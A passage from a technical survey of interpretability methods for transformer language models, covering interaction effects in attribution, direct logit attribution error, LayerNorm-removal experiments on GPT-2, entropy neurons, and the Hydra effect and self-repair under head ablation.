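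A real neuron receives input from hundreds of components. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), nonlinear activations typically create interactions of all orders, so the neuron's output also includes terms that belong jointly to three or more components.

### Two neurons and four rules

Two small examples show how far the possible scores can diverge. Both use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and both set $x=y=1$. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ works like a logical AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are present. The function $\min(1,x+y)$ works like an OR, because either input is enough. It equals $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, so one neuron and an output bias can compute it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the OR function and a one-input version of the AND function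 to show where gradients are misleading.

| Score for each input | ReLU(x+y−1) | min(1, x+y) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed | 1 | 0 |
| Gain when added alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 (bias: −1) | 0 (bias: 1) |
| Gradient averaged from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction term | 1 | −1 |

The removal loss correctly gives the effect of deleting one input while keeping the other. But the two inputs' losses add up to 2 for the AND neuron, whose output is only 1, and to 0 for the OR function, even though removing both inputs lowers its output by 1.

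Gradient times input correctly predicts the effect of small changes in the input. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 lowers the AND neuron's output by 0.1 and does not change the OR function's output. The scores add up to the output only if the bias is also given a score. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proved that the output of any ReLU network equals gradient times input plus the sum of gradient times bias over every bias in the network. For a smooth activation function such as GELU, the intercept of the tangent line acts as an extra bias that changes with the input.

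Averaging the gradient while both inputs rise together from zero gives scores that sum to the output, with no share assigned to the bias. The AND neuron is off for the first half of the path and the OR function is flat for the second half, so each input gets 0.5 in both cases. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the change in output from adding an input over every order of adding the inputs, also gives 0.5 because it splits the interaction equally. Equal shares reasonably describe how two interchangeable inputs produced an output of 1, but they can't predict the effect of deleting one input, which lowers the output by 1 for AND and leaves it unchanged for OR.

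Srinivas and Fleuret proved that, for piecewise-linear functions in general, no rule that scores only the inputs can produce scores that both account for the output and depend only on the linear piece that applies at the input. Their example is a function equal to $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are above 1. At (4, 4) the averaged gradient gives scores of 10 and 6, but at (1.5, 1.5) it gives 2.5 and 3.5. The ranking reverses even though the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at both points.

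The table also assumes that removing an input means setting it to zero. If the experimenter instead replaces it with an average value of 0.5, the AND neuron's output falls by 0.5 when either input is replaced and by 1 when both are, so the interaction disappears. The OR function's output stays at 1 whether one or both inputs are replaced. An interaction therefore depends on the replacement values as well as on the function. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference based on which difference one wants to measure.

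One could report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the inputs. With more than two inputs, though, a report limited to lower-order interactions still has to assign the higher-order terms to something. *Faith-Shap* (2022) reviews several indices for doing this. Each is the only index that satisfies its own list of axioms, so choosing an index means choosing which axioms to accept.

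### Gated MLPs

Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which two functions of the same input are multiplied. Leaving out biases, the formula is

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\big[(W\hat{x}) \odot \sigma(V\hat{x})\big],$$

where $W\hat{x}$ is the value stream, $\sigma(V\hat{x})$ is the gate and $\sigma$ is a curved function. Even without the curve, multiplication creates an interaction. If one component supplies a value of 1 and another a gate of 1, the product is 1 and removing either component costs 1. Gradient times input gives each of them 1, twice the output in total, and there is no bias to absorb the excess. Freezing the gate makes the scores add up by giving all the credit to the component that supplied the value. Freezing the value stream would give it all to the other component, and the sum would be just as exact.

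Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study networks that drop $\sigma$ altogether. For neuron $a$, with $w_a$ and $v_a$ the matching rows of $W$ and $V$, the activation is then an exact sum over pairs of components:

$$(w_a^\top \hat{x})(v_a^\top \hat{x}) = \sum_j\sum_k (w_a^\top \hat{c}_j)(v_a^\top \hat{c}_k),$$

where $\hat{c}_j$ is component $j$'s output divided by the frozen scale. Terms with $j=k$ belong to one component and the rest belong to pairs. No larger groups appear. If the layer has biases, an extra input fixed at 1 brings them into the same formula, so a bias forms pairs with components like any other input. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform only slightly below SwiGLU, the gated design in common use. But models that keep the curved gate also keep the higher-order terms.

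The result of freezing part of a gated MLP also depends on where the experimenter freezes it. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines MLPs that weaken a truth signal in small language models. Replacing the value stream with its average over a pair of inputs recovered two to eight times as much of the signal as averaging the gate, when the gate was averaged after its activation function. Averaging the gate before the activation function reversed the sign of the result, because applying a nonlinear function to an average generally gives a different value from averaging the function's outputs.

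### Attention weights

Attention heads multiply functions of the stream too. The score that decides how much position $q$ takes from position $s$ is

$$\frac{(W_Q\hat{x}_q)^\top(W_K\hat{x}_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the query and the key, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, point out that the score splits into a sum over the components behind the query if the key is fixed, and over those behind the key if the query is fixed. The softmax then couples all positions, since a larger weight on one leaves less for the others. Finally, the head multiplies the weights by the values.

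Suppose a head attends equally to two positions whose values read out as 1 and 0, so its output is 0.5. One earlier component raises the attention score of the first position by $\ln 3$, which moves its weight to 0.75, and another doubles the value at that position. The first change alone gives 0.75, the second alone gives 1, and both together give 1.5. The interaction term is $1.5-0.75-1+0.5=0.25$. An analysis with frozen attention weights would capture the second component's effect but miss the first's.

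### Credit to the last writer

Components also interact because later ones compute their outputs from earlier ones. If a head writes a vector at right angles to the readout direction, and a later MLP turns that vector into one that adds 1 to the logit difference, the MLP's DLA score is 1 and the head's is 0. Deleting either one lowers the logit difference by 1, so their total effects add up to 2. In a chain of ten such steps, the direct scores would still add up to 1, while the total effects would add up to 10.

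Even if the MLP and every other part of the network were linear, the effects of deletions would not add up, because a contribution that passes through two components reaches the output only if both are present, as in the AND example. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses the smallest case, a head and the MLP in the same layer. A frozen estimate computes the MLP's output once and keeps it fixed when the head is removed, whereas the actual network recomputes it from the changed residual stream.

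The UNPACK method of Chen and colleagues traces credit backward from each component's DLA score. It divides a head's credit among the positions the head read from, and an MLP's credit among its neurons. It then passes each share to the earlier components that supplied the inputs, and repeats this until the credit reaches the embeddings. At each head, it sends one third of the credit through each of the query, key and value. Those thirds are a convention, like the equal split of an interaction, though Chen and colleagues found their results stable under other settings.

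The routes UNPACK traces can be informative. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads steer them away from the repeated name by changing their queries. In all 100 prompts tested, UNPACK found S-inhibition heads among the query inputs of the name movers, with a median rank of first. It also gave high credit to components in the first layer, but their credit barely changed on matched prompts with no repeated name. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components act like a bias, and caution that a component can contribute a lot without being causally necessary.

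### What a linear lens can correct

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) look for heads that help a model answer questions from a long text. They score each head directly by projecting its output onto the answer token's row of the unembedding matrix. They list three sources of error in this direct score, which omits the final rescaling, any amplification or cancellation by later attention, and any transformation by later MLPs. They argue that rescaling and later attention are linear in the head's output, so a learned linear map could in principle correct for them, but that no linear method can account for MLP composition.

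They use the tuned lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, it learns a matrix and a bias that turn the residual stream at that layer into a prediction of the model's final output.

The claim about rescaling is true only if the scale is frozen. The correction is then one number per token, the same for every head, so rankings at that token do not change. But removing a head changes the scale, and a fixed matrix cannot reproduce that change.

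A later attention head is linear in its input only if its attention weights are held fixed. An earlier head's output at the answer position can enter a later head at that position as part of the value, scaled by the later head's attention weight on its own position. The same output also changes the later head's query, which can shift its attention across the whole text. This second effect is nonlinear because it passes through the softmax.

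For MLPs, the claim is wrong in the other direction. The tuned lens learns to predict the complete model's output, so its matrix includes the average linear part of what later MLPs do. It misses the part that varies from input to input, as it does for attention and normalization, so it is more useful to distinguish average from input-specific behaviour than to distinguish the three sources. The lens also learns from correlations, so it can give weight to a direction that usually accompanies the answer even if later layers don't use that direction. The list also omits the second scale that output normalization adds in Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.

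The linear correction has mixed experimental support. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the top 20 heads ranked by attention alone cut ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 ranked by direct score. Correcting the direct scores with the tuned lens closed much of this gap for the largest sets of heads, but for small sets, ablating the heads ranked by uncorrected scores did more damage. Gema and colleagues conclude that errors in the direct path do not cleanly explain the anomaly.

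They also compared the uncorrected scores with activation patching, which includes all three effects. The two methods' top ten lists had only two heads in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. This comparison cannot show which source of error caused the disagreement, and patching one head at a time may underestimate the importance of heads whose work other heads can take over. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced ROUGE-L from 0.401 to zero, so the high-scoring heads clearly mattered as a group.

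### Why the effect of a set differs from the sum

Write $\Delta$ for the loss from removing a set of components while the rest of the model runs. For two components,

$$\Delta(A,B) = \Delta(A) + \Delta(B) - I_{AB},$$

where $I_{AB}$ is the interaction term with $A$ and $B$ in place of $x$ and $y$. If they depend on each other, as in the AND example, the sum overstates their joint effect. If they can replace each other, it understates it. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved the general version: the effect of a set is the sum of its members' effects plus a term for every pair and every larger group within it.

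In GPT-2 Small, they found joint effects both larger and smaller than the sum of the individual effects. In a task where the model must complete a year range with a later year, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered performance by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum, so the two partly substitute for each other. In indirect object identification, they paired each S-inhibition head with each of nine earlier heads that detect a repeated name or pass that information on. All 36 pairs had a joint effect smaller than the sum, as expected of components that work in series.

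Replacing the outputs of more heads can have a smaller effect. Replacing those of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but shift the output towards the wrong name once the circuit's outputs are replaced.

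The same algebra applies to one component and everything that bypasses it. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in the rest of the stream at that point. Vaidvanathan and colleagues showed that the interaction is

$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the two prompts. The interaction is therefore averaged curvature multiplied by the sizes of both changes. It vanishes if the later layers respond linearly over that region, and it tends to be small if the prompts are nearly the same.

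Interactions between components make the result of activation patching depend on which prompt supplies the background. For one name mover head, inserting its original output into a run on a prompt with no repeated name raised the logit difference by 2.575. Replacing its output in the original run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction, −2.281, accounts for the gap. Across all heads in GPT-2 Medium, the rankings from the two directions of patching had a correlation of 0.15 on this task. The correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 Small on a grammar task whose prompts differed by a single word.

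Some standard benchmarks would not reveal this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, whose correct circuits they know. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction of this kind in 99 of 129 such models, because the compiler stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream. Components of a trained model share directions, so good results on compiled models are weak evidence that a method will work on trained ones.

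### The cost of measuring interactions

Deleting Qwen3-4B's 1,189 components one at a time takes 1,189 runs per prompt, and deleting every pair takes another 706,266. At a hundred runs a second, that is about two hours for one prompt and 82 days for a thousand. Deleting every group of three would take about 280 million more runs per prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call exact methods intractable for the models researchers now care about.

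Measuring interactions only among components that already have high scores reduces computation, and Dhamdhere and colleagues use this shortcut for the features of their models. However, it can exclude important components, such as backups that act only after another component fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and deletion effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component, so no score built from these quantities can distinguish the two.

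Their alternative is to remove a chosen set $S$ of components and measure how much this changes the effect of deleting each remaining component. For a component $u$, the change equals the sum of all interactions, of any order, between $u$ and members of $S$. With the three main name mover heads of GPT-2 Small as $S$, the method takes two reference runs and two runs for each of the other 141 heads, or 284 runs per prompt. Testing all pairs of heads would take 10,296 runs and still miss higher-order interactions.

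The missing interactions are large in this circuit. Deleting the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, but deleting them together with eight known backups lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the eleven separate effects. The conditional method ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. To get the saving, the researcher has to choose $S$ beforehand and learns only the combined interaction with it.

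The result also depends on what replaces the deleted outputs. Gong and colleagues used zeros, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues used outputs from prompts with other names. Only four of the eight backups behave like name movers. With the second method, three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

Induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, shows the same kind of redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides a group of linked heads into five induction heads and the rest. Ablating the whole group destroyed far more of the model's induction ability than ablating the two parts separately did in total.

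## Experiments on models with normalization removed

In an ordinary transformer, normalization and interactions between components both distort attributions, so it is hard to tell how much error each one causes. Baroni, Khara and colleagues separated the two by removing LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their first version of the paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (July 2025), concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The version for ICLR in April 2026, renamed *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claimed only that these models perform comparably without LayerNorm at inference, and kept the same findings about attribution.

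### Replacing the scale with a constant

Baroni and colleagues replaced each token's own standard deviation, the scale in LayerNorm, with a fixed number:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over the tokens in a batch at the moment of replacement. This makes the layer linear apart from a constant, so an analyst can fold all of it into the next weight matrix.

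Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. The loss usually jumped after each replacement and fell again within a few training steps. They began with the LayerNorms that feed the MLPs, going from the first layer to the last. Then they replaced those that feed the queries and keys, then those for the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. GPT-2 uses one LayerNorm for queries, keys and values together, but splitting it made training more stable. GPT-2 Small had 37 replacements, made between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. GPT-2 XL had 145 replacements, the last at step 722 of 800.

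A fixed divisor suits every token only if their streams have similar standard deviations, so an auxiliary loss penalized differences at the final LayerNorm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

The target $\hat\sigma$ is the batch average, excluding first tokens and end-of-text tokens, whose residual stream vectors have unusually large norms in GPT-2. An early version of the procedure without this loss worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small using 500 million tokens, while the newer procedure needed about 157 million.

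Baroni and colleagues compared each model without LayerNorm to the original GPT-2 and to a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact and no auxiliary loss. The table shows the loss of the model without LayerNorm minus the loss of each comparison model, in nats per token. The Pile is a large, varied text collection, and the filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

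| Model | OpenWebText, vs. original | OpenWebText, vs. control | Filtered Pile, vs. original | Filtered Pile, vs. control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.0209 | +0.0671 | +0.0858 | +0.0645 |
| Medium | −0.0503 | +0.0252 | +0.0962 | +0.0628 |
| Large | −0.0239 | +0.0144 | +0.0812 | +0.0085 |
| XL | −0.0515 | +0.0253 | +0.0253 | +0.0171 |

Comparing the models without LayerNorm to controls that were fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact is fairer than comparing them to the original models. On OpenWebText, the models without LayerNorm beat the originals only because they had extra training on that text. On the filtered Pile, about nine tenths of the gap between GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm and the original also appears in its control, so fine-tuning caused most of it. Removing LayerNorm still made every model slightly worse, and longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the difference.

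A rarer and much larger failure appeared on the unfiltered Pile. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference in means. They contained tabs, form feeds or unusual line breaks that the fine-tuning text lacked, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. LayerNorm limits the size of the vector that reaches the unembedding, but the constant divisor that replaces it lets that vector grow with the residual stream.

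### Direct scores compared with direct effects

To measure the error in DLA scores, Baroni and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. For each of its 144 heads, they computed the DLA score for the logit of the correct next token and the direct effect on the same logit, with the scale recomputed. They summarized the disagreement as a normalized mean absolute error:

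$$\mathrm{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\mathrm{DE}_i|}\times 100\%,$$

where DE is the direct effect.

| GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The zero error follows from the algebra, since a DLA score equals the direct effect whenever the scale is constant. Any other result would have meant a mistake in the code, such as counting LayerNorm's bias as part of each head's output. The empirical finding is that the average error in an ordinary GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average size of the effect. The control's error was somewhat larger, but the two intervals overlap so much that fine-tuning may not have changed the error.

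Because the measure divides one average by another, it doesn't show how the error varies from head to head. Such a wide interval from about 74 million comparisons suggests that the error is very uneven. The measure also doesn't show whether DLA ranks the heads correctly. Despite a 49% error, DLA could still identify the ten most important heads, but it could do badly if the error falls mainly on those ten.

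The 49% figure also depends on whether the logits were centred, meaning that the average over the vocabulary was subtracted from each one. Baroni and colleagues don't say, and their formulas include no such step, although centring the unembedding matrix beforehand would have the same result. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 30, the average logit is 20, and a head adds 0.5 to the correct token and nothing to the average. If deleting the head changes the scale by a ratio of 1.01, the scale-change formula gives an error of 0.295 in the raw logit and a direct effect of 0.205, so the error is 144% of the effect. With centred logits, the error is 0.095 and the direct effect is 0.405, so the error is 23% of the effect. Centring can also increase the error, for example when the raw logit is near zero. The 49% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error in logit differences, which most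 circuit studies measure.

The test also covers only direct effects, so a DLA score with no error here can still be far from the total effect.

### Attribution patching without normalization

The second test was of attribution patching and included the responses of later layers. In a 2023 post on the method, Neel Nanda called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Because the gradient through normalization is orthogonal to the residual stream, the estimate misses any part of a patch that points along the stream. If this were the main source of error, removing LayerNorm should have made the estimates much more accurate.

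Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts for indirect object identification, varying the names, places and objects. They paired each prompt with versions that had the names in other orders. At each layer and position of GPT-2 Small, they patched the whole residual stream, where attribution patching is known to be especially inaccurate, and compared the resulting logit difference with the gradient estimate. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over positions in the fine-tuned control and subtracted the same sum for the model without LayerNorm, so a positive number would mean smaller errors without LayerNorm.

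The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were no better without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues infer that the attention softmax and the MLPs are the main limits on accuracy. This fits the theory of interactions, which arise even when every scale is constant.

This result may not hold for smaller changes. Replacing the whole stream is about the largest change one can make at a position, and large changes make the curvature of every nonlinear step matter more. Normalization might account for a larger part of the error when only a single head's output is changed. Fine-tuning may also have changed the other nonlinear steps. Without LayerNorm, attention and MLP layers receive inputs whose size varies more from token to token, which could push their activation functions further from their linear range. LayerNorm could then account for more of the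 original model's error than this comparison suggests.

Together, the two tests locate the errors fairly well. Normalization is the only nonlinear step between the final residual stream and the logits, and it causes large errors in the attribution scores for GPT-2 Small. Removing normalization does little to reduce the errors for effects that pass through later layers, because enough other nonlinear steps remain.

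### Confidence neurons

Stolfo and colleagues trace the entropy neurons described earlier, which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons, back to work by Katz and Belinkov in 2023. Katz and Belinkov noticed that some GPT-2 neurons had long output vectors but barely interacted with the unembedding matrix, and guessed that these neurons regularize the model by adding a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues later found the same neurons independently and named them entropy neurons. They showed that raising the activation of these neurons changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens, more than raising the activation of other neurons did. Neither group explained how neurons that barely write to the logits could change the entropy this much.

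In 2024, Stolfo and colleagues traced the effect to the final normalization scale, which the neurons raise by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Among the last-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small, those with the largest share of their output in directions that the unembedding maps nearly to zero also had the largest share of their effect through this scale.

If the neurons affect the output only through the normalization scale, they should have no effect in a model that divides by a constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium. They looked for neurons with long output vectors and a nearly uniform effect on the logits, and the same three ranked highest in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. They then replaced these neurons' activations with their averages over 1,000 sequences. Replacing all three lowered the original model's entropy by more than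 3% but changed its loss by only about 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control, and neither entropy nor loss changed in the model without LayerNorm.

This strongly supports the mechanism, although the result in the last model was nearly guaranteed mathematically, since the neurons' output had almost no other way to reach the logits. The effect was also weaker in the control, so ordinary fine-tuning evidently disabled part of the mechanism, and removing LayerNorm accounts for only part of the drop from the original model. Baroni and colleagues have no good explanation for the weaker effect in the control. They also found that the neurons mattered less in larger GPT-2 models, possibly because the directions that the unembedding ignores are less clearly separated in those models.

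When normalization was removed, entropy neurons lost their function but kept their long output vectors and nearly uniform effects on the logits, so identifying them from weights alone can be misleading. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the ten whose effects on the logits varied least. By this test, base models and their post-trained versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. The paper concludes that these neurons cannot explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. But neurons with unchanged weights can still have different effects if their activations or the rest of the residual stream change. A better test would be to ablate the neurons once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it frozen.

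### Overconfidence

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Medium became overconfident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the confidence neurons is a likely cause. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three in the control made the control's entropy match that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06. The neurons could therefore explain that model's extra confidence, but not its worse predictions.

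Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, describe another possible cause. With a final normalization, lengthening the stream cannot change the loss. Without one, suppose the model gives the correct token probability $p$ and a logit that exceeds the next-highest by $m > 0$. Kanavalau and colleagues proved that the slope of the loss $\ell$ along the stream $x$ satisfies

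$$x^\top \nabla \ell \le -(1-p)\,m < 0.$$

Without the final normalization, training can lower the loss on tokens that the model already gets right just by making the residual stream longer, which enlarges every logit. This effect has been called logit chasing. In small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the logits grew rapidly once the final normalization was removed. A penalty that tied the scale to a fixed target largely stopped the growth.

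Baroni and colleagues used an auxiliary loss whose target moves with the batch average. This loss keeps tokens similar to one another but allows all their streams to grow together, so logit chasing could have contributed to the overconfidence. The slides for their 2026 presentation still list the cause as an open question. The overconfidence was smaller in GPT-2 XL. Its entropy without LayerNorm was 2.381, slightly below the original's 2.396 but above the control's 2.358, although its calibration was slightly worse than that of both.

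### How far the modified models resemble the originals

The design isolates normalization well. The original and control models have normalization and the third model doesn't. The control accounts for the extra training, though not for the auxiliary loss. But conclusions about ordinary models also depend on whether the modified model still works in much the same way. Baroni and colleagues think its internals are similar, but advise caution in using it as a stand-in for the original.

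In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, an early attention layer increases the length of the first token's residual stream from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the auxiliary loss, so the loss is not the only cause.

Large values like these seem to serve a purpose in ordinary models. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalization turns the extreme streams of such tokens into nearly constant vectors with a few large entries. Heads can then use these tokens as attention sinks, positions that absorb attention when a head has little to collect elsewhere. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) examines large values that appear in the same few dimensions at nearly every token. These values raise the scale and so shrink all the other entries,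 as confidence neurons do, but inside the network. Removing them without compensation worsened performance.

Neither mechanism can operate in a model with constant divisors. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3% after normalization was removed. Most of the attention sinks remained, so they must depend partly on something other than the length of the residual stream vector. A circuit study of the modified model could miss behaviour that the original produces through normalization, and the exact DLA scores would not reveal the omission.

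GPT-2 is also an old design, without gated MLPs, output normalization or normalized queries and keys, and the original tests of DLA and attribution patching covered only its smallest size. The 49% error may not hold for Qwen3 or Gemma 3, because their residual streams grow differently and a single head makes up a different share of the total.

### Other models without normalization

Researchers can also train a model without normalization from the start, as Nabeshima did with TinyModel (2024), a small model trained on children's stories for interpretability research. Baroni and colleagues expect this approach to work only for small models. Larger models usually need something in place of normalization to keep training stable.

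*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces normalization with Dynamic Tanh, which applies $\tanh(\alpha x)$ to each entry of the stream, with $\alpha$ learned. Transformers with this function matched or beat ordinary ones in vision and language tests. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study of toy language models, argues that this success suggests normalization may help mainly by squashing extreme values. GPT-2 XL's failures on unfamiliar characters fit this idea, since dividing by a constant does not squash them.

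Dynamic Tanh replaces LayerNorm's shared scale with a tanh on each entry, which is also nonlinear. Changing one entry no longer rescales the others, but components that write to the same entry still interact. Suppose two components each add 1 to an entry and $\alpha = 1$. The output is $\tanh 2 = 0.964$, and an equal split gives each component 0.482. Deleting one of them leaves $\tanh 1 = 0.762$, a loss of only 0.202. To keep the scores additive, an analyst would have to freeze a separate ratio of output to input for every entry of the stream, whereas LayerNorm requires freezing only one number.

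Kanavalau and colleagues remove normalization gradually during training, using a single gate that blends each normalization layer with a learned linear map and shifts from the first to the second. This let them phase out all the layers together, whereas replacing them abruptly had broken GPT-2. After they removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL, its loss on the filtered Pile was 2.400, compared with 2.399 for Baroni and colleagues' model. Its loss on the full Pile was 2.65, so the extreme failures did not recur.

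Their preferred version keeps the final normalization because it makes training more reliable. The final scale is what makes a DLA score differ from the direct effect, so that difference remains. However, each layer reads the stream through a fixed linear map, and the only remaining scale is a single number per token that a researcher can report separately.

Few newer language models have had their normalization removed. The 2025 write-up mentioned unfinished work on Pythia, a family of open models for research, and the 2026 slides leave open whether removal generalizes beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Kanavalau and colleagues removed all normalization from TinyStories models that, like Llama, have RMSNorm and gated MLPs, and loss rose by 0.8% to 1.8%. However, these models have at most 30 million parameters, and the researchers measured loss and speed rather than the accuracy of attributions.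 Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *DaMN*, also removed normalization from image models to save time and energy.

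## Experiments that delete components from unmodified models

Removing normalization helps locate the errors in attribution, but it also changes the model. Deletion experiments leave the weights unchanged and compare a component's DLA score with the total effect of ablating it.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison of this kind in *The Hydra Effect*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, such as that Honus Wagner played baseball. For every attention layer and MLP layer, they computed a DLA score, which they call the direct effect, for the model's top token. Then they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured the total effect on that token's logit.

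On most prompts and in most layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct-contribution score. The effect was expected to be at least as large as the score, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the last layers, which have few layers after them to respond to the ablation.

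McGrath and colleagues recomputed every later layer's score in the ablated run to find what made up the difference. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many later MLP layers, which had lowered the top token's logit in the ordinary run, lowered it less after the ablation.

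Either response can make an ablation show no effect, but the two have different consequences for attribution. If a later layer contributes only when the first layer is missing, the first layer's score correctly describes the ordinary run, and the ablation hides that layer's contribution. If a later layer was already erasing the first layer's output in the ordinary run, the score overstates what the first layer added to the final logit.

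Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. When an early layer was ablated, later attention layers did much of the compensating. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of the compensation came from later MLPs, which reduced the logit less than they normally do.

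Researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which could teach a model to develop redundant components. Chinchilla also compensates for deleted components but was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a large change, and the Counterfact prompts all ask for facts. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on general text. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 models on up to 1 million tokens of the Pile, and larger models such as Llama-7B on fewer. For each token, they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token, after subtracting the average logit. They defined self-repair as

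$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DLA}.$$

Suppose a head scores 0.5, and replacing its output brings the score to about zero but lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. By this definition, self-repair is the error from using the score to predict the total effect, whatever causes that error and whether or not any later component compensates for the change.

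For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablation lowered the average logit by less than the head's score predicted, and results were similar in later layers of the other models. This self-repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still did some damage. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layer after them because the model runs attention and the MLP in parallel.

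The results differ greatly between tokens, which the averages do not show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For two of the heads, the loss tended to grow with the score, with much scatter. For the other two, L23H1 (layer 23, head 1) and L20H14, they found no clear relation, although L20H14 had substantial scores. On some tokens, ablating a head with a positive score raised the correct logit.

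Some of this scatter may come from the choice of replacement outputs. McGrath and colleagues found that an ablation's effect varied considerably with the prompt that supplied the replacement, so they averaged over 15 prompts. Still, a head's score on a single token is weak evidence of what ablating the head at that token would do, even when the average over many tokens is informative.

### Repair by the final scale

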